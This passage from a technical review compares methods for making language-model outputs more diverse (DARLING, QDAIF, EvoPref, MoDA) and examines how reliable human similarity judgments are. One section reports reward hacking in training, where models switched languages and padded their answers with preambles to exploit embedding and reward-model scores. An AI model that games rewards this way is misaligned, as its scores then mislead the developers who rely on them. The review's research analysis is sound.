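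*Forty Shades of Blue* reports the second retraining. The paper introduces a method that trains several numbered modes of one model to differ from one another, and it tests DARLING both with Li and colleagues' recipe and with a different mix of prompts. It measures diversity as the average embedding distance on four creative writing and scientific ideation tasks, and general capability as the average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

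| Method | Diversity, four tasks | Diversity without PreScience | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.164 | 0.167 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, original recipe | 0.229 | 0.242 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, mixed prompts | 0.312 | 0.235 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 0.284 | 66.2% |

DARLING clearly increased diversity this time. The large figure for mixed prompts comes mostly from PreScience, where the model proposes a future research paper. Diversity on that task more than tripled, but the quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33, so many of the new proposals were probably poor. Without PreScience, the two versions of DARLING are about equal, and DivPO is ahead of both. Li and colleagues found the reverse order, but they counted distinct answers rather than measuring embedding distance, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

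Average capability stayed stable under the original recipe, but scores on individual tests changed substantially. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82% to 55%, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 48% to 69%. These shifts may be unrelated to the diversity reward. Neither team reports a matching run of quality-only GRPO, so their results can't test the original paper's central claim that DARLING prevents the collapse such training would cause.

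## Populations in language-model alignment: EvoPref and MoDA

DARLING changes the reward and trains a single model. In a population, a candidate can survive without winning every comparison, as Picbreeder's branches did. Researchers have tried language-model populations made up of finished texts, small sets of weights added to one model, and modes that a single model adopts on request. Each attempt also includes some pressure on the candidates to differ. A developer can apply that kind of pressure to a single model too, so it is hard to tell what the population itself contributes.

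### Keeping the texts

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran MAP-Elites on texts, using language models for the steps that normally need hand-written code. Their method, QDAIF, prompts a model with a few stored texts to generate a similar new one. It then prompts a second model with questions about the new text, such as whether it is a good story about a spy and a politician, or whether it is closer to romance or to horror. The probabilities of the possible answers determine the text's quality score and its position on each axis of the archive.

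When the model judged the texts, QDAIF had higher QD scores after 2,000 steps than four simpler ways of producing the same number of texts. The difference was much smaller on a QD score computed from human ratings, where QDAIF got 0.772 and repeatedly prompting the model with the same three examples got 0.767. The texts from repeated prompting had a higher average quality rating, 4.13 compared with 3.90 for QDAIF. The researchers and some colleagues rated the texts without knowing which method had produced each one.

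For poetry, the archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones, and GPT-4 both wrote and judged the poems. Out of a possible 250, QDAIF scored 130, repeatedly rewriting one seed poem scored 99, and asking for 200 poems without further guidance scored 76. But asking GPT-4 for a random combination of genre and tone each time did about as well as the best version of the search. If someone can name the cells, a capable model can fill them on request, and the archive mostly stores the results.

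Naming the axes also limits what the search explores. When Bradley and colleagues used "hero spy" and "hero politician" as the two ends of an axis, many stories followed only the hero and left out how the two characters interacted. Axes learned from readers' similarity judgments, as in QDHF, might avoid this problem.

EvoPref and MoDA both change the model that writes the texts. QDAIF leaves that model unchanged, so a user who asks the model for one story still gets its usual story.

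### How EvoPref evolves adapters

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) keeps a population of LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the adapted model uses W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 together, or 0.8% as many. Many adapters can therefore share one base model, which in *EvoPref* is Mistral-7B-Instruct.

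Three automatic scores between 0 and 1 guide the search. A reward model scores helpfulness, a safety classifier called Llama Guard scores harmlessness, and accuracy on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, scores honesty. The search works like this:

1. Start with 32 adapters with small random weights and an empty archive. The archive cuts each score into ten intervals, for a total of 1,000 cells.
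2. Have every adapter answer the same 256 prompts, and compute its three scores.
3. Store each adapter in the cell for its scores if the cell is empty or if it dominates the occupant. One adapter dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one.
4. Choose parents from the population. Draw two adapters at random and keep the one that fewer layers of other adapters dominate. If they tie, keep the one whose scores are farther from its neighbors' scores. (This is NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for searches with several objectives, and the tie-breaker is its "crowding distance".)
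5. Make 32 new adapters by adding random noise to the parents' weights. With a probability of 30%, also blend the adapter with one from the archive.
6. Return to step 2 with new prompts, for 50 generations.

Suppose adapter X scores 0.86 for helpfulness, 0.78 for harmlessness and 0.50 for honesty. On the same measures, Y scores 0.74, 0.95 and 0.52, and Z scores 0.73, 0.94 and 0.50. Y dominates Z and both fall in the same cell, so the archive keeps Y. It also keeps X, because X is more helpful than Y but Y is more harmless, so neither dominates the other.

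The blending step averages the two parents' B matrices and, separately, their A matrices. This keeps the rank at 16, but the product isn't the average of the parents' changes to the model. With equal weights, each parent's change gets a weight of only one quarter, and the rest comes from multiplying one parent's B by the other's A. If two adapters have the same effect but opposite signs in both matrices, which is possible because (−B)(−A) = BA, blending them equally cancels their changes to the model. The step still seems to help, since coverage was 3.5 points lower without it.

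### EvoPref's results

Guo and colleagues compared EvoPref with DPO, ORPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model), and three other evolutionary algorithms. CMA-ES optimizes a single weighted sum of the three scores, while MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA, like EvoPref, search for many trade-offs between them. Every method had 48 GPU-hours per run, and the table shows medians over 30 runs. The collapse rate is the share of prompts on which responses are more than 90% similar to a template, and self-BLEU measures how much wording the responses share. Lower values on both measures mean more varied responses. RewardBench tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher.

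| Method | Preference coverage | Collapse rate | Self-BLEU | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.8% | n/a | 0.379 | 71.3% |
| DPO | 67.1% | 23.3% | 0.414 | 74.9% |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 20.6% | 0.389 | 75.0% |
| CMA-ES | 72.5% | 18.1% | 0.361 | 74.0% |
| MOEA/D | 76.9% | 15.5% | 0.342 | 74.5% |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2% | 14.1% | 0.327 | 74.8% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% | 11.0% | 0.297 | 75.5% |
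| EvoPref without archive | 71.2% | n/a | 0.343 | 73.1% |
| EvoPref without crowding distance | 70.0% | n/a | 0.352 | 74.0% |

EvoPref does best on every measure. It leads ORPO by only half a point on RewardBench, so the main argument for it is its diversity results.

### Preference coverage is a measure of accuracy

The paper defines "preference coverage" as the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy is above 60%. It therefore measures how many topics a method handles well, not how many different preferences a model can satisfy, as the name suggests. A model that always gave the same correct answer to a given prompt could have 100% coverage, and a model with ten good answers to every prompt would score no higher. Collapse rate and self-BLEU measure variety, but only in wording and format.

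DPO and ORPO each produce one model per run, while EvoPref produces an archive of more than 100 models. Guo and colleagues don't explain which models' answers they scored for EvoPref or how they combined them into one figure. If they drew responses from several adapters, self-BLEU and the collapse rate compare many models with one, and some of EvoPref's advantage comes from using more models. They report the best single adapter for safety as a separate entry, "EvoPref-Best", but give no diversity figures for it.

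The coverage figures seem to involve some averaging that the paper doesn't describe. With 50 clusters, each run's coverage must be a multiple of 2%, so the median of 30 runs must be a whole percentage, but the reported medians are 82.5% for EvoPref and 67.1% for DPO.

Random search reaches 68.8% coverage, slightly above DPO. It tries random adapter weights and keeps the best, so it learns very little. Most of the coverage probably comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, but the paper gives no figures for that model without an adapter.

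The methods also learned from different information. DPO and ORPO learned from HH-RLHF's 170,000 preference pairs, while EvoPref took only prompts from that dataset and optimized the three automatic scores. Two of those scores overlap with the tests. Llama Guard also judges the safety evaluation, and the 100 honesty questions come from TruthfulQA, on which the paper reports results. EvoPref leads on both tests, 91.2% to 89.7% on safety and 53.3% to 51.5% on TruthfulQA, as one would expect of any method that optimized those scores. CMA-ES is a fairer baseline because it uses the same three scores. It trails EvoPref by 10 points on coverage, though it too ends with a single model.

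### An archive of scores

MAP-Elites separates a solution's characteristics from its quality, but EvoPref's axes all measure an adapter's quality. If two adapters are equally helpful, harmless and honest, they occupy the same cell even if one always suggests beaches and the other always suggests cities, and the archive keeps only one of them. Two adapters that both suggest beaches can occupy different cells if one gives more safety warnings. The archive therefore preserves trade-offs between helpfulness and caution, which can be useful but differs from keeping several kinds of good answer.

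Guo and colleagues inspected 100 responses and found that some adapters were concise, some cautious and some thorough, although none of the scores measured style. They also report that 23% of archived adapters had scores in regions that no gradient-trained run reached. The other 77% were in regions that at least one such run reached, so the archive's range seems to overlap heavily with what DPO and related methods produce across runs.

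The description of the archive is also inconsistent. It held 187 adapters on average, each in its own cell, and 34% of them, or about 64, supposedly scored above 0.82 for helpfulness and between 0.75 and 0.85 for harmlessness. But those ranges touch only two intervals on each axis, so even if the adapters were spread over all ten intervals for honesty, there would be room for only 40.

There is a similar problem in the theory. The paper estimates the expected share of preference modes the archive will find as at least

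1 − exp(−μT / (N · c))

where μ is the number of adapters, T the number of generations, N the number of cells and c the average number of cells per mode. With μ = 32, T = 50, N = 1,000 and c = 4, the exponent is −1,600/4,000 = −0.4, and the result is 0.33. The paper states 0.80 and calls this consistent with the observed coverage. Leaving out c gives 0.80, so that is probably what happened. At c = 4, the search would need about 200 generations to reach 0.80.

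The formula also gives a lower estimate when c is larger, even though a mode that spans more cells should be easier to hit. It predicts how many modes the archive contains, whereas the observed 82.5% is the share of prompt clusters with good accuracy, so a match between the two would mean little. Guo and colleagues do describe the analysis as motivation and not a guarantee.

No independent replication of EvoPref is known. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), the first author's doctoral thesis, presents the method again but measures coverage on a 75-cell "behavioural grid", so the results aren't directly comparable. With 30 runs, the differences in the table are unlikely to be due to chance, but the measure is unclear and no people evaluated the answers.

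### MoDA: six roles in one model

*Forty Shades of Blue* puts the population inside a single model. Its method, MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), adds a line to the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's request. The line gives the model a role number from 1 to 6 but doesn't describe the role. During training, the model answers each prompt once in every role, and each answer earns a reward for differing from the other five. The roles share all their weights, so an update for role 2 also changes role 5. The training algorithm is GRPO, as in DARLING.

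Without the role line, the model gives a single ordinary answer. This addresses a weakness of methods that diversify a model unconditionally, which also vary the answers to questions with only one correct answer, such as when Einstein was born.

Each answer's diversity reward is its embedding distance to the nearest of the other five answers. If two roles suggest a beach trip, both get almost no reward, however unusual the other four answers are. If the reward used the average distance instead, the two beach trips would still get a good reward for differing from the rest.

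### The quality gate

A model can easily earn such a reward without being useful, because nonsense is far from everything. MoDA therefore pays the diversity reward only for answers that pass a quality gate. Before training starts, the frozen original model answers every prompt five times, and a reward model scores those answers. The threshold for that prompt is

τ = lowest + α · (highest − average)

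where α is a setting. The full reward for an answer with score s and nearest-neighbor distance d is

r = μ · tanh((s − τ)/σ) + 100 · g · d − penalties

where g is 1 if s is at least τ and 0 otherwise, μ caps the quality reward, and σ is larger when the original model's average score is further above its lowest.

Suppose the original model's five answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. The next table shows three new answers, with μ = 1, σ = 3 and no penalties. The scores and settings are invented, except for the weight of 100.

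| Answer | Score | Distance | Quality reward | Total with gate | Total without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and fairly ordinary | 7 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Acceptable and unusual | 4 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Poor and very unusual | 3 | 0.40 | −0.17 | −0.2 | 39.8 |

The poor answer would earn the most by far without the gate, but it earns the least with it. Among answers that pass, distance matters much more than quality, so the acceptable answer beats the good one. The threshold in this example is below the original model's average of 5. The gate keeps out answers that are worse than the model's usual range and does little to favor the best ones.

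As the example suggests, training without the gate greatly reduced accuracy. When the researchers added quality and diversity together, with the same weight of 100 on diversity, accuracy on seven standard benchmarks with the role line on fell to 5.4%, compared with 71.6% with the gate. Training on the diversity reward alone gave 10.7%, and that model's answers had an average embedding distance of 0.993, which means that answers to the same question had almost nothing in common. With the role line removed, the same model still got 61.1% right, close to the original 62.9%, so tying the behavior to a prompt had contained most of the damage.

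### How models gamed the rewards

The gate depends on a reward model, which a language model can learn to exploit, so MoDA also penalizes specific tricks. One is switching languages, because an embedding network trained mostly on English tends to place a Chinese answer far from an English one even if they have the same content. Language switching was a severe problem with GLM-4-9B, and the researchers had to raise the penalty sharply (the paper gives its new weight as 10 in one place and 100 in another). DARLING's word-based variant had also led to language switching. Other penalties apply to answers longer than 512 tokens and to answers that mention their role number.

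GLM-4-9B still learned to pad its answers with preambles that began "As a model...". The reward model favors long answers. Removing the preambles raised GLM-4-9B's quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30. The original model scored 4.14, so the padding explains less than half of the drop.

QDAIF had a related problem even though it involves no training. The judging model's quality ratings mostly agreed with people's, but the correlation weakened among texts rated between 0.995 and 1. A search that keeps only the top text in each cell will collect the texts that the judge overrates. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several different judges, which would help only if the judges don't overrate the same texts.

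### What MoDA gained

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B with its written-out reasoning ("thinking") switched off. Diversity in the table is the average embedding distance between ten answers to the same prompt.

| Task | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat (open-ended requests) | 0.132 | 0.482 | n/a | n/a |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
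| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience (future papers) | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

MoDA's diversity averaged 0.419 over the four tasks, compared with 0.271 for DivPO and 0.229 for DARLING with its original recipe. Quality rose on one of the three tasks that measure it and fell slightly on the other two. PreScience scores a proposal by its similarity to one real paper, so any method that varies its proposals will tend to score lower there.

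For Infinite-Chat, the paper measures quality as benchmark accuracy without the role line. That accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but it doesn't measure whether the varied answers were good. Most of the rise comes from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag (48% to 73%) and TruthfulQA (22% to 58%). With thinking switched on, the original model already averaged 75.8%, and MoDA added one point.

With thinking on, diversity on Infinite-Chat rose from 0.136 to 0.909, uncomfortably close to the 0.993 of the model trained for diversity alone. On NoveltyBench, diversity tripled but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so the gate evidently let through many worse answers in this setting.

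Training rewards embedding distance, so a large gain on that measure is unsurprising. The paper also uses a classifier that estimates whether two answers are meaningfully different. With MoDA, the classifier's score on Infinite-Chat rose from 0.400 to 0.472, while the diversity-only model reached 0.656. MoDA therefore closed 28% of the gap to the diversity-only model on this measure, compared with 41% on embedding distance. The classifier learned from another model's labels, and no people judged the answers.

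The examples in the paper are mixed. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, MoDA named 40 different ones and the original model named 18. When asked for a well-received book, the original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, while MoDA's roles gave six different titles. Four of those were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, so the roles apparently produced variety by completing similar phrases. When asked for a reply to the chess opening 1. b3, one role proposed a move for White instead of Black, and two others gave the same answer almost word for word.

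### Storage, cost and the user

The three methods make very different demands on whoever runs them.

| | QDAIF | EvoPref | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer stores | An archive of texts for each request | One base model and about 187 adapters | One model |
| Training | None during the search | 48 GPU-hours on A100s | About 96 GPU-hours on H200s for two passes over the data |
| Getting six different answers | Run hundreds or thousands of steps, then show six cells | Choose six adapters and run each | Run the model in six roles |

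QDAIF has to repeat its search for every new request, which may be acceptable for a collection of poems but is too slow for a chat.

EvoPref's archive takes little storage. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model is tens of megabytes in size, according to Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) in *PopuLoRA*. At 20 megabytes each, 187 adapters would need less than 4 gigabytes, while the base model needs about 14 at 16 bits per weight. Existing software can also send requests for different adapters through the shared base model in one batch. The difficulty is choosing which adapter to use. A hospital could pick a cautious one once and use it for everyone, which is the kind of use Guo and colleagues have in mind. But a user who wants six kinds of weekend trip gets little help from adapters sorted by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

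MoDA is simpler to serve. The application leaves out the role line for ordinary questions. When the user wants options, it runs all six roles, which takes six times the compute of generating one answer. It can then show all six answers, rank them with a reward model, or have another model combine them. Someone still has to decide which requests call for options.

### Is it the population or the diversity reward?

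MoDA's ablations come closest to separating the two. The researchers trained one version with the same diversity reward but role 1 for every answer, and another with six roles but only the quality reward. The table shows diversity on Infinite-Chat.

| Reward | At most one role | Six roles |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| Quality only | not tested | 0.131 |
| Quality and gated diversity | 0.239 | 0.257 |

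One role with the diversity reward gets 86% of the full method's gain over the original model, while six roles without the reward get none. Multiple roles can also do worse than one. When the researchers replaced the numbers with six written personas, such as a patient educator and a skeptical analyst, diversity was 0.194. With six different opening words, it was 0.197. The single-role model can still give ordinary answers when its role line is left out.

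These runs lasted two passes over the data, while the main run, which reached 0.482, lasted four. The roles may need more passes to become distinct, in which case longer training would widen the lead of six roles over one. There is no four-pass run with a single role to check this.

EvoPref's ablations fit the same pattern, as far as its coverage measure can be trusted. Without the crowding distance, its 32 adapters had the same coverage as a single ORPO model, and without the archive their coverage was barely higher. Woolley and Stanley's failed attempts to re-evolve the Picbreeder skull also used a population and a single score. But EvoPref didn't test diversity pressure without a population, so its ablations can't show whether that would work.

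Creus Castanyer and colleagues provide the best evidence that a population can help by itself. They trained four teacher adapters to write programming problems and four student adapters to solve them. A student earns rewards for correct solutions, and a teacher earns them for problems that its current student often fails but sometimes solves. Neither reward measures diversity. Every ten steps, the search replaces the weakest member of each group with an altered copy or a blend of stronger members.

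The baseline was a single adapter that both wrote and solved problems, and it ended up writing problems it could reliably solve. The population's problems kept getting harder and more varied. Its members then solved an average of 27.0% of LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, compared with 17.3% for the single adapter. On seven math benchmarks they averaged 38.2%, compared with 34.1%. Even the weakest member scored higher overall than the baseline.

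However, the researchers gave each of the eight adapters as much compute as the baseline, so the population had about eight times as much in total. A program also checks the answers here, which makes exploration much safer than it is with stories or advice. Since the teachers and students have opposing goals, the gain may come more from separating the two jobs than from having four adapters for each.

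A direct test would train several models independently, with no archive, roles or exchange of weights, and pool their answers. If six such models, trained from different random seeds, gave answers as varied as those from MoDA's six roles for the same number of GPU-hours, the coordination between roles would add nothing. None of these papers reports that comparison. Guo and colleagues already have most of what they need for it, because their 30 ORPO runs produced 30 models. They could pool the answers of several and score them as they scored EvoPref's archive. This would give ORPO a larger budget, so a higher score for EvoPref would be much stronger evidence in its favor. They also discuss "rewarded soups", which fine-tunes one model per objective and averages the weights in different proportions, but they did not use it as a baseline.

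## How reliable human judgments of similarity are

QDHF, DivHF and DARLING treat people's similarity judgments as the standard a diversity measure should match. If raters attend to the wrong feature or disagree, a measure fitted to their answers inherits the problem. The three projects give little evidence of how common this is, because they used simulated answers or labels that may come from a single person.

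### Whether people notice differences in content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested how well people and automatic metrics can tell varied content from varied wording. They had crowd workers write sets of texts so that they would know each set's diversity in advance. Each worker gave five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times. In reply to someone asking what they missed in the first 20 minutes, a varied set includes "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a rephrased set has five ways of saying "not much".

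The study used 100 sets of each kind for each of three tasks: ending a story, replying to a Reddit comment, and completing a three-word prompt. Ten other workers rated every set from 1 to 5. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the kind of set. The number in brackets is the share of sets that the best cutoff sorts correctly. The two kinds are equally common, so a measure that separates them perfectly has a correlation of only about 0.87, unless it gives tied scores.

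| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 (77%) | 0.34 (67%) | 0.33 (68%) |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 (90%) | 0.59 (79%) | 0.68 (81%) |
| People rating diversity | 0.85 (95%) | 0.63 (81%) | 0.78 (89%) |
| People rating diversity of content | 0.84 (94%) | 0.67 (83%) | 0.75 (88%) |
| People rating diversity of form | 0.35 (65%) | 0.56 (79%) | 0.40 (68%) |

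People judge the diversity of story endings almost perfectly, and distinct n-grams do poorly on replies and completions. People are substantially better than any automatic metric on stories and completions but barely beat a 2019 embedding model on replies, so Tevet and Berant's conclusion that people are substantially better overall holds for only two of the three tasks. The human scores are averages of ten ratings, so a single rater would probably do worse. Some of the errors may come from the writers, since a worker who ran out of ideas would have written a repetitive set that was still labeled varied.

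Asking people specifically about content made little difference, which suggests that they judge content by default. They had more trouble judging form alone. The writers had varied their wording in both kinds of set, but people rated the sets with varied content as more diverse in form. Part of that difference is real, because new content almost always requires new words.

In a second test, a model wrote the texts at different sampling temperatures. Distinct n-grams did best, correlating with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human judgments. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes wording. A researcher who validated metrics only by raising the temperature would therefore tend to pick one that tracks wording.

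They also compared ratings of a whole set with similarity ratings of every pair, averaged over the set. On replies, the whole-set ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with temperature, and the averaged pair ratings had 0.74. They recommend rating whole sets, which would count against methods that rely on comparing a few items at a time. But if temperature mostly changes wording, the lower correlation could also mean that people pay less attention to wording when they compare pairs. They did not repeat the comparison on the sets with known content, and they did not test questions about three items.

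In the pilot study, people gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but bad. In the main study, workers therefore first rated the quality of one response and were then told to ignore quality when rating diversity.

### Newer tests of automatic metrics

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 diversity metrics on sentences that had to include given words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". In one example, a metric based on shared word sequences scored four near-paraphrases as more diverse than four sentences describing different situations (0.593 against 0.486). The Vendi score, computed from embeddings, correctly scored the near-paraphrases as less diverse (1.9 against 2.7). Metrics based on wording were reliable on well-written sentences but gave high scores to sentences whose words were in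 random order.

GPT-4o supplied the diversity ratings in this study. When asked which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87% of the time, even though the researchers had randomized the order. They therefore had it score each set separately. Its preferences then matched those of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on 70 pairs. All 70 pairs were well written, so this check doesn't cover the shuffled sentences, though few people would consider those new ideas.

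Some researchers validate metrics without asking for similarity ratings. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) checked their metrics against the topic labels of research papers and Wikipedia articles, and against the accuracy of models trained on the texts. The first check works for datasets with known topics, but stories and advice rarely come with topic labels.

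### How often people agree

Tevet and Berant measured whether average ratings match a known difference. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* instead reports agreement between individual raters, for 100 stories that both people and a language-model judge labeled.

| Label | Two people agree | Judge and person agree |
|---|---|---|
| Genre (nine options) | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone (three options) | 84.6% | 81.7% |
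| Style (three options) | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Average | 84.8% | 85.4% |

The paper's headline figures are higher, at 91.6% and 89.9%, because they include quality checks such as whether a story is complete. On the diversity labels, the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, so replacing a person with the judge makes little difference here.

Still, 85% agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. To decide whether two stories share a genre, a rater has to label both. If disagreements on the two stories are independent, two raters agree on both labels only 65% of the time (0.806²), though raters whose labels don't match may still both conclude that the stories differ. Some raw agreement is also due to chance. If 80% of the stories had one style and 10% had each of two others, two people assigning styles at random in those proportions would agree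 on 66% of the stories.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked 22 people directly whether two answers differ. Each person judged 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers. Overall agreement was 90%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. Agreement was lowest for creative writing, at 74%. If that figure is the share of rater pairs that agreed, it is about what eleven raters would reach if one or two of them dissented on every question. Creative writing is also where variety matters most and a learned measure would be most useful.

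### Same answer, different solution

Whether two texts are alike also depends on the reader's purpose. One of Jain and colleagues' sample questions asks how many divisors 196 has. One solution lists the divisors and counts nine. Another factors 196 as 2² × 7², adds one to each exponent, and multiplies 3 by 3. A grader who checks the result would call the two solutions the same, but a mathematician would call them different because only the second is practical for very large numbers whose prime factors are known. Neither is wrong, so when a similarity question doesn't state the purpose, each rater has to choose one.

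Jain and colleagues therefore define difference separately for eight kinds of task. Half of their raters saw the task's definition, and the other half were asked only whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. The table compares the second group's majority vote with embedding distance and with three language-model judges that used the task definitions. The last two columns are rank correlations.

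| Task | What makes two answers different | Agreement among people | Embedding distance | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with one right answer | None expected | 99% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Question with several right answers | Another right answer | 99% | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | Another option | 87% | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Math problem | Another strategy | not tested | not tested | not tested |
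| Practical problem or design | Another strategy | 92% | 0.66 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Encyclopedia question | Another factual perspective | 85% | 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.87 |
| Creative writing | Other creative elements | 74% | 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| Advice or opinion | Another view | 92% | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Across all tasks, the judges' correlations were 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a vocabulary measure. Most of the judges' lead comes from tasks where the difference is easy to state. On creative writing, embedding distance did better than two of the three judges. Each task has only 15 pairs, so one or two pairs can change a task's correlation a lot.

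The NoveltyBench classifier had a correlation of only 0.60 with human judgments overall and 0.13 on questions with several right answers. DARLING used the same training labels as the classifier, so this is another reason to want human ratings of DARLING's results.

The two groups of raters' majority votes correlated at 0.90, so people mostly apply the task definitions even without seeing them. Math might be an exception, but Jain and colleagues left it out because their annotators lacked the training. Raters who can't follow a proof might judge similarity by length or notation, so a developer who wants a learned measure for proofs would need raters who can follow them.

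Jain and colleagues also put the definitions into prompts. Given a general prompt for different answers to a question with one right answer, models gave about two distinct answers in five tries, so at least one was wrong. With the task-specific prompt, the three commercial models gave only one distinct answer. On math problems, general prompts did not produce different strategies, while the task-specific prompts produced two or three. The judges who counted these differences used the same definitions as the prompts, which favors the new method.

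### What the "Artificial Hivemind" study measured

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity on a much larger scale, using 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. The main paper covers 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models gave the same motto word for word. If this is right, pooling several companies' models would add less variety than one might hope.

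Jiang and colleagues compare these figures with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. They call this only a reference for the scale, and it is a very low baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examines answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues report 61% above 0.8, in a test with a sampling method meant to add variety. The comparison is rough, because the 61% seems to describe averages per request and not single pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a real but smaller effect remains.

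They also found that prompts can change embeddings more than they change ideas. When they told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of directions in which the pooled embeddings vary rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, as labeled by a language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. But the labeler failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, so it may have missed some new ideas.

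Neither study has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Similarity judgments collected online face the same risk. The short-story paper has human stories for comparison because its prompts come from a forum where people had posted stories. Those stories had an average embedding distance of 0.297, compared with 0.125 for the original Llama model. The human stories were much more varied, but each set had several authors, while a single model wrote each set of model stories.

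### Raters who disagree about quality

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human ratings of quality, not similarity. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared the answers in each of ten pairs. Raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Most preference datasets have only a few raters per item, too few to distinguish an answer that everyone finds average from one that some rate highly and others rate poorly.

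Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language-model judges, and 56 language models, whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each answer. All three kinds of score correlated less with the human ratings when answers were of similar quality and when raters disagreed. They argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people value equally, so training favors one of them for no good reason.

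The drop in correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because correlations fall whenever the average ratings are closer together. If average human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, and a reward model reproduces them with random errors of the same size, the correlation is 0.71. In a subset where the ratings vary half as much, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45, although the reward model is just as accurate. The answers people disagree about most are likely to be such a subset, because their averages tend to fall near the middle of the scale. A better test would compare the reward models with a single rater, by checking how well each predicts the average of the other 24 raters on the same answers. If the reward models fall further behind that rater where people disagree, they do have a problem with contested answers.

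### How an average loses a distinction

Like a reward model, a similarity measure fitted to pooled judgments can miss distinctions that only a minority of raters make. Suppose trips A and B are to beaches, trip C is to the mountains, and only B is wheelchair accessible. 80% of raters sort by scenery and group A with B, while the other 20% sort by access and group A with C, because they can't go on either trip.

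The table shows the distance between each pair as the share of raters who call the pair different. The last column shows B's advantage under DARLING's reward, again without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery group | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Access group | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.28 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.08 |
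| Average | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.01 |

The majority vote is the same as the scenery group's measure. An archive built on it puts A and B in one cell and keeps A because A has higher quality. The archive still holds two kinds of trip, but a wheelchair user can't take either. DARLING's classifier also makes yes-or-no decisions, so training it on majority labels would make B less likely.

The average keeps a little of the minority's distinction, and B's advantage is close to zero. But if an archive's cells are wider than 0.2, A and B still fall in the same cell. DreamSim filtered its training data for unanimous answers, which discards more of the minority's view than averaging does. Six random raters asked whether B or C is more like A would all agree about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), almost always on B.

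As with preferences, a minority's answers may reflect mistakes or a real distinction, and the agreement rates above can't show which. Asking the same people again after a few weeks could, because people with a stable view should match their own earlier answers more often than they match other raters' answers.

### Ways to keep the minority's distinctions

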